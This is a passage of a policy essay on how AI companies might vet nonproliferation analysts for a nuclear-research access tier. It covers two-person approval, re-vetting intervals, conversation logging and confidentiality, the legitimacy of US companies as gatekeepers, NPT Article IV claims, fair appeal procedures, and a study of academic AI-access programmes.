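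Two-person approval prevents one user from doing something sensitive alone. It helps against a liar, a bribed analyst or an account thief, since each would need somebody else to agree. The thieves who robbed the Northern Bank got round such a rule by coercing both managers. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the database that recorded the thefts by guards, which suggests that requiring a second person is a serious obstacle but won't always prevent abuse.

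Thiergart and colleagues reserve two-person approval for critical operations on the most valuable models. An analyst who needed a second person's approval for fifty questions a week would go back to an ordinary chatbot. At Assessment Access, the level for studying the security of particular sites, a second person could instead approve each project at the start, much as the owner of a computer system approves a security test.

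Expiry and re-vetting are meant to catch analysts who were honest when approved but later become untrustworthy, and former employees whose accounts nobody closed. *Human Resources and Insider Threat Mitigation* (2020), from INSA, an American intelligence and national security association, argues that screening at hiring or at long intervals isn't enough, because warning signs usually build up over time. The SL5 draft would require rescreening every 18 months for staff in the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for those in the most sensitive, and also when staff change roles or monitoring raises a concern.

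These intervals are still long. If an analyst became disloyal at a random moment, the next 13-month check would come 6.5 months later on average. If each check caught only half of disloyal analysts, the average delay would be 19.5 months. Khan stayed on the centrifuge project for no more than about a year and a half after India's test. Annual checks might have caught him, but an investigation when he first asked a colleague to photograph drawings would probably have caught him sooner. A nuclear tier should therefore re-vet people when their employer, funding or country of residence changes, and treat the annual check as a backstop.

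### What the logs reveal

Logging creates a confidentiality risk that user caps and hardware keys don't. A month of logged requests shows which country an inspector suspects and which explanations the inspector has ruled out. For the Washington analyst, the log would include the names of companies that don't yet know anyone is investigating them. With ordinary company-held logs, a US company would have all of this information.

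Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the protections on stored conversations. Employees can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

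Those rules are reasonable for a bank or a software firm, but the exception for flagged conversations removes much of the protection for nuclear analysts, because their most sensitive conversations are also the most likely to be flagged. Anthropic could therefore read, and keep for longest, the material that an inspectorate most wants to protect.

Stored conversations would also attract thieves. Iran allegedly wanted the questions inspectors planned to ask, and an inspector's requests to a model would contain very similar information. A company that stored these requests to catch misuse would have to defend them against the same states the inspectors were watching. The Federation of American Scientists studies US government secrecy, so it worries instead that the company might have to hand over records to that government.

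Anthropic knew that customers would dislike data retention. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it said the policy posed real risks to its business but was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic probably believes retention works, since it accepted those risks, but that doesn't prove that it does.

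### Customer-held logs

Both companies have since designed systems that look for patterns across conversations without staff reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, where they are encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems search the conversations, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Customers see the full alert and can share the conversation to appeal.

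Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts directly to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries that restrict who may see certain information. The design suits the IAEA well because it has even stricter restrictions of this kind. Its own security officers could investigate an alert about an inspector without telling Anthropic which country the inspector was studying.

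Some information would still leave the agency. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even for customers whose conversations it doesn't store. An unusual run of nuclear alerts from an inspectorate might hint that something was happening, but wouldn't identify the country. The model also has to process each request to answer it, so customer-held logs don't solve the legal problem of showing a state's confidential declaration to an outside company. Anthropic's examples of cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so the agency's logs could still be stored on an American company's servers, although under the agency's own encryption keys.

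The greater weakness is that the customer itself might be abusing its access. If a front organisation got through vetting, it would receive the alerts about its own staff and ignore them. A single corrupt administrator could do some of the same damage. Bunn and Sagan recall that Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's internal database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation. An approved organisation should therefore send alerts to somebody who doesn't use the tier. The company should also receive at least the category and severity of each alert, as in OpenAI's design, so that it can suspend an account when nobody responds.

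Small organisations may not be able to run such a system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to staff the alert queue. A think tank with twelve employees may have only a part-time IT contractor, who isn't qualified to decide whether a question about enrichment is unusual. Several institutes could share a reviewer, but each would be showing its investigations to someone who also works for the others, and some of them compete for the same grants.

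### Unlocking less instead

The company could also protect confidentiality by making access narrow enough that it doesn't need detailed logs. If an abuser can learn little from a tier, the company has less reason to record what honest users ask. It could, for example, give an institute access for one project, with three named users and an end date. It could also allow questions about procurement patterns but not about how inspectors detect cheating.

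This works well for Desk Access. The company could require hardware keys, store only the results of automated checks, and reserve human review for accounts with several serious alerts. This approach would miss some misuse, but a smuggler with this level of access would gain only a little. The Washington analyst would probably accept it more readily than a system that might let strangers read notes on an unpublished investigation.

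Narrow access works less well for IAEA inspectors, who follow a trail from one subject to another and can't always say beforehand which questions they will need to ask. If a project limit had to name the state and facility, the application would reveal the information that going without logs was meant to protect. Broad access, with logs held by the agency, is the better choice for the IAEA. The agency already has staff who protect confidential information, and its inspectors know so much that a rogue one would gain relatively little from the model.

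The Islamabad lecturer has the hardest choice. An individual applicant has no security office to hold the logs, and giving them to the university could expose the lecturer's criticism of Pakistan's nuclear policy to people who report to the government. Leaving the logs with the American company would avoid that, but might look like collaboration with a foreign power if anyone in Pakistan found out. The company could offer the lecturer Desk Access without storing conversations. If the lecturer wanted to apply for Verification Access, the company could first explain what it would keep and who could read it.

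## Whether US companies have the standing to decide

A lecturer in Islamabad who relies on an American company for access may struggle to convince colleagues that the company has no influence on the research. The same doubt could spread to the whole field. Nonproliferation analysts judge every state, including the United States, which has nuclear weapons and has promised in the Nonproliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament. If analysts need approval from American companies to use the best tools, and those companies consult American officials, then the US government has some influence over who can use those tools to scrutinise it.

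Analysts who have to renew their access every year might soften their criticism of American policy, perhaps without noticing. Even if they didn't, another government could dismiss their findings because an American company had supplied the tool and chosen who could use it. Such distrust is more likely than self-censorship, because it requires only suspicion, and a government accused of cheating has a strong motive to express it.

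A tier could also skew the field toward the United States and its allies without affecting anyone's judgement. Suppose that, without the tier, 80 analysts in the United States and allied countries and 20 elsewhere would each write ten papers (the numbers are invented). If the tier admits 70 of the 80 but only 5 of the 20, and raises its users' output by half, the share of papers from elsewhere falls from 20% to about 16%. If it triples their output, the share falls to 12%. Each paper might be fair, but questions that interest people in Islamabad or Jakarta would get a smaller share of the field's attention.

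### Who holds this view

Nobody seems to have made this argument publicly about analysts' access to AI, but people outside the West have made parts of it. Alvira, a researcher in New Delhi, comes closest in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (2025). She accepts that AI is inherently political and that its use raises questions about unequal power between countries. She asks how anyone could show that the AI used in IAEA inspections doesn't discriminate between states, and who would answer for its errors. She also says that many states without nuclear weapons are wary of strengthening nonproliferation while disarmament is stalled. A tier for nonproliferation analysts would strengthen nonproliferation without advancing disarmament.

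Alvira still wants states to use AI, beginning with technical uses that few would dispute, such as analysing satellite images. She also suggests that independent experts from many regions share their research with every country.

According to a United Nations meeting record, Indonesia argued in 2024, on behalf of the treaty's non-aligned members, that restricting peaceful-use exports to developing countries is inconsistent with the treaty. A nuclear tier that turned away most applicants from those countries would invite the same objection.

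The treaty's members could have discussed access to AI at this spring's Review Conference, which they normally hold every five years. Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The UN's official account, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), describes AI as destabilising and reports no discussion of who should be able to use it. An early draft of the final document referred to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The fourth revision dropped that reference but still mentioned discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. The members failed to agree on a final document, for the third conference in a row.

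The preparatory meeting in 2025 had a similar focus. Alvira records that Brazil, South Korea and the African Group spoke about AI in the control of nuclear weapons, while El Salvador asked for more attention to the technology's benefits. Governments' silence on access is only weak evidence that they are content to let companies decide it. They were occupied with disputes over Iran and Ukraine, and probably few diplomats have had a model refuse their requests. The next Review Conference is in 2031, and by then companies may have settled in practice who gets access.

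The closing session showed why trust would be hard to get. The American delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator", and Iran's delegate replied that the United States, Britain and France were violating the treaty by keeping their arsenals. Either government would readily reject an analysis that depended on the other's permission.

### What the companies can reply

A company may choose its customers, and having a good use for a product does not give anyone a right to it. The company also built the model, and if an approved user does harm with it, the public and perhaps the courts will blame the company, not the critics who wanted more people admitted.

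The argument that a business may choose its clients works better for a company acting alone than for one acting with officials. Anthropic already shares some reviews with the US government, and the June directive showed that officials can overrule a company's choice of customers. An applicant refused on official advice has a complaint against a state, which can't claim to be only a business choosing its clients. The argument is also weaker when equally good suppliers share a government and a list of worrying countries, because refusal by one is then close to exclusion rather than an inconvenience. Open-weight models reduce this problem, as long as they remain good enough for the work.

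Every alternative gatekeeper has interests too. Governments protect their allies, states run the IAEA, and professional societies have members in the industries they would be judging. An analyst who avoids American approval by downloading a Chinese model depends on Chinese developers for the next version. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable on AI and nuclear risks, participants observed that private firms lead AI development and that no international mechanism governs it. They also doubted that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work.

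No gatekeeper is perfect, but some are worse than others. A company that fears a scandal will be too ready to refuse strangers, but it has little reason to care whether a think tank embarrasses the Pentagon. Anthropic, which the administration blacklisted in February, may have less reason to care than most companies. An analyst who criticises American policy is therefore safer if a company decides alone than if it decides with officials. The distinction may not matter to a foreign government that sees little difference between American firms and the American state.

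Analysts can make their own findings easier to trust. The IAEA already uses information from third parties, some of whom have an interest in the result, and its inspectors check that information. An analyst who cites the trade records, rather than the model's assessment of them, gives readers evidence that doesn't depend on who supplied the software. For an important finding, an institute could repeat the analysis with an open-weight model from another country. These steps might persuade undecided governments, though not one determined to reject the result.

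Checking doesn't remove the dependence on the company, though. A company can withdraw a model in the middle of an investigation, whereas a government that gives inspectors a tip can't stop them from reading it later. Any institute that joined a tier should keep a way to work without the model.

A company could also address Alvira's point about disarmament fairly easily. People who study how to verify cuts in existing arsenals, including the American one, need much the same help as people who look for new weapons programmes, so the company could admit both groups to a tier on the same terms.

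### Entitled or merely eligible

An applicant who meets the conditions a gatekeeper has set is eligible for access. If the gatekeeper refuses anyway, the applicant is disappointed, but the refusal wrongs them only if they were entitled to access, which is a stronger claim than eligibility.

Article IV of the nonproliferation treaty is the obvious basis for such a claim. It protects every member's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints this year's conference agenda, which repeats the article's two qualifications, "without discrimination and in conformity with articles I and II". Article I forbids states with nuclear weapons to help others get them, and Article II forbids the other members to acquire them. Article IV also commits members to the fullest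 possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for peaceful uses.

Governments care a good deal about this right. The non-aligned members submitted a paper on it, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, 2025), and Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers* lists another from Iran. Before the 2026 review conference, *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) described a deep divide between states with and without nuclear weapons over how to balance disarmament and peaceful energy. Yet most states praised draft paragraphs on wider access to peaceful uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

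Someone could use this to claim a right to AI access. They could argue that a model that explains published reactor research is passing on scientific information, that analysts help keep nuclear energy peaceful, and that a tier that refused whole nationalities would be discriminatory.

Article IV gives this claim little support. It grants rights to states rather than individuals, and it doesn't bind companies. It also concerns the use of nuclear energy, while analysts mostly study whether others are using it honestly. Pakistan never joined the treaty, so the Islamabad lecturer can't even ask a government to complain under Article IV. The Vienna inspector works for the IAEA, which isn't a party either.

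Article IV has more force when American officials help vet applicants, because it binds the United States. If officials vetoed every applicant from a member state who wanted help with civilian reactor research, that state could add the refusals to its existing complaints about export restrictions. The officials would reply that Article I takes priority wherever the AI's answer might assist a weapons programme. Diplomats would argue about this for years, and the applicants would not have access in the meantime.

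Article III, the basis for the IAEA's inspections, gives the inspector a better claim, because states that give an agency a job should also give it the means to do the job. But this is a claim on governments, which could pay for access or authorise it under Part 810, and it doesn't oblige any company to sell.

"Entitled" can still mean more than "eligible", because applicants are entitled to a fair procedure. A company that publishes conditions and invites people to apply leads them to expect equal treatment. An applicant who meets those conditions can't insist on getting the product, but can fairly insist on the same treatment as other applicants, and on an explanation if the treatment differs.

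### What a fair procedure would include

Anthropic publishes more about its cybersecurity programme than most companies do, so its programme is a useful comparison. The right-hand column below is a suggestion for a nuclear tier.

| Standard | Anthropic's published terms | Suggested rule for a nuclear tier |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Set out for each level, though meeting them doesn't guarantee approval | The same, with sensitive details left out |
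| Reasons for refusal | An email gives the decision, with no promise of reasons | A general reason within ten days |
| Independent appeal | None described | A panel from outside the company |
| Notice before withdrawal | None described | Immediate suspension for suspected misuse, otherwise 60 days |
| Figures on refusals | None described | Published every year |

Some smaller details of the process are helpful to applicants. Someone who applies for a higher level but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues, and applicants can download a copy of what they submitted. They can also reapply after a week, which lets them quickly correct a mistake such as using the wrong account, but this isn't an appeal because the company that rejected them decides again.

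Other schemes offer applicants less. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and they must ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI lists what it considers, including security controls and the intended use, but a small institute with no account representative would find it hard even to apply. Anthropic calls the decisions in its AI for Science scheme "final and binding", but that matters less because the scheme doesn't loosen any protections.

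Companies have a reason to explain refusals only in general terms. If they tell a smuggler which referee failed to convince them, the next smuggler will find a better one. A reason such as "we could not confirm your employer" reveals little and still lets an honest applicant fix the problem.

An outside appeal panel would have little work in such a small field. If 400 people applied, the company refused 5% and half of those appealed, the panel would have ten cases. At ten hours each, they would take 100 hours. A retired inspector, a lawyer and an academic from outside the United States could manage that alongside other commitments. The company should be able to overrule the panel for safety reasons, provided that it tells the applicant and publishes how many times it does so.

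Advance notice is trickier, because a dishonest user would spend the notice period extracting as much as possible. When a company suspects misuse, it should suspend access first and explain afterwards. But analysts can also lose access because a company changes its terms or closes a programme, and there is no good reason to do that without notice.

These rules would make it harder to refuse someone access for criticising American policy, and easier to notice if it happened. A foreign government could still object that an American company was making and applying the rules.

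### From approval to actual use

Refusal figures would also miss people who are approved but then can't use their access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined this problem in programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, started with 15 programmes as they stood on September 19, 2026. To be included, a programme had to offer advanced models or computing power for AI, be aimed at academic or nonprofit researchers, publish its terms, and be taking applications or expecting to. Ten qualified, of which AI companies ran six, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. Of the five rejected, three had passed their deadlines and two offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI.

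Each programme was then coded on ten points in two separate AI-assisted readings. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements that only an institution could meet, but each reading found just three across all ten programmes. Nine programmes stated who was eligible, and five restricted the type of institution.

The programmes were much vaguer about what happened after approval. Six didn't say how long access lasted. Seven reported no measure of whether people used their access or achieved anything with it. Depending on how the programmes are read, five or seven didn't say who was responsible for what users did, and eight or nine gave approved users no clear way to start using their access without further action by the institution.

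Lavinda also followed her own case. She had won a 25-seat workspace for her research team, but her university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She asked the department whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific data, and what approval they would need. The system created a ticket, but eighteen days later she had no substantive answer, and she still had none when she published. The AI company had already said yes, so the university caused the entire delay.

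One case can show that this happens but not how often. Lavinda was a participant, the date of her request rests on her own account, and somebody may have been working on an answer without her knowing. The coding is also weak, because the two readings agreed on whether there was a clear route to use for only five of the ten programmes. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The "eight or nine" includes programmes where the route was merely unclear, so it isn't a count of proven obstacles. Both readings found all ten programmes easy to discover, but that result was almost certain because Lavinda had admitted only programmes with public terms. A scheme like OpenAI's special access, where applicants go through an account representative, would probably have failed her test.

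The study is also mostly about free seats and credits. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is the only one of the ten that resembles a nuclear tier, and it did better than most. It stated how long approval lasts (normally a year, and about six months for high-risk work). On both readings, it divided responsibility between the parties but lacked a clear route from approval to use.

How soon a researcher can start using a tool depends on who at their institution must approve it. The director of a twelve-person think tank might do so within a day. A lecturer at an underfunded public university may need a signature from an office that has never considered the question, and working on a nuclear subject won't speed that up. If the company's approval lasts half a year, a 60-day wait would use up a third of it, so a nuclear tier should start the term when the researcher first uses the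 tool. The company could also give the university's lawyers a short document explaining what data it keeps and who is responsible for what.

Lavinda proposes that programmes record how many awards lead to real use, how long that takes, whether the institution has cleared the work, and whether use continues after, say, 90 days. A nuclear tier should break these figures down by region and size of institution, because a company might approve applicants from rich and poor countries at the same rate even though most of the analysts using its tier work in Washington.

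### When companies fund the people they vet

The Frontier Model Forum paid for its 2025 workshops with the VCDNP. The forum's member companies might one day have to decide whether VCDNP staff qualify for a nuclear tier. The VCDNP report from the workshops discloses the funding and describes the research as independent. One of its two authors has worked on AI and nuclear security in the AI industry.

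The report concludes that responsibility for reducing the risks "will fall disproportionately on the international nuclear security community". This conclusion suits AI companies, but it may be true, since no company can control what people do with open-weight models or, as the report points out, anticipate every weakness at every nuclear site. The report also recommends that AI developers stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information about facilities. Nothing suggests that the forum influenced the conclusion, but a sceptical reader in Tehran or Islamabad would want to see the same conclusion from another source.

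Other funders have their own biases. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, and the Federation disclosed this too. Few centres in the field could stay open if they accepted money only from people with no opinion about nuclear weapons or AI.

A company that both funds researchers and controls their access to a model has two sources of leverage over them. An institute that has upset the company can look for another grant, but it may not find another model as good. Researchers might therefore hesitate to publish weaknesses in the model's protections, which the company most needs to hear about. Not all researchers are deterred from criticism, however. Lavinda discloses that she has access through one of the programmes she criticises.

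The company could keep the staff who award grants separate from the staff who vet applicants, and bar anyone it funds from the appeals panel. It should also publish approval rates for applicants it has funded and for everyone else. If it approved 95% of its grantees and 75% of the others, it should explain the gap, which might be innocent because it had already checked the grantees once. Finding panel members without ties to the industry will get harder as AI companies pay for more of the field's research, so the company should appoint the panel before it awards any grants.
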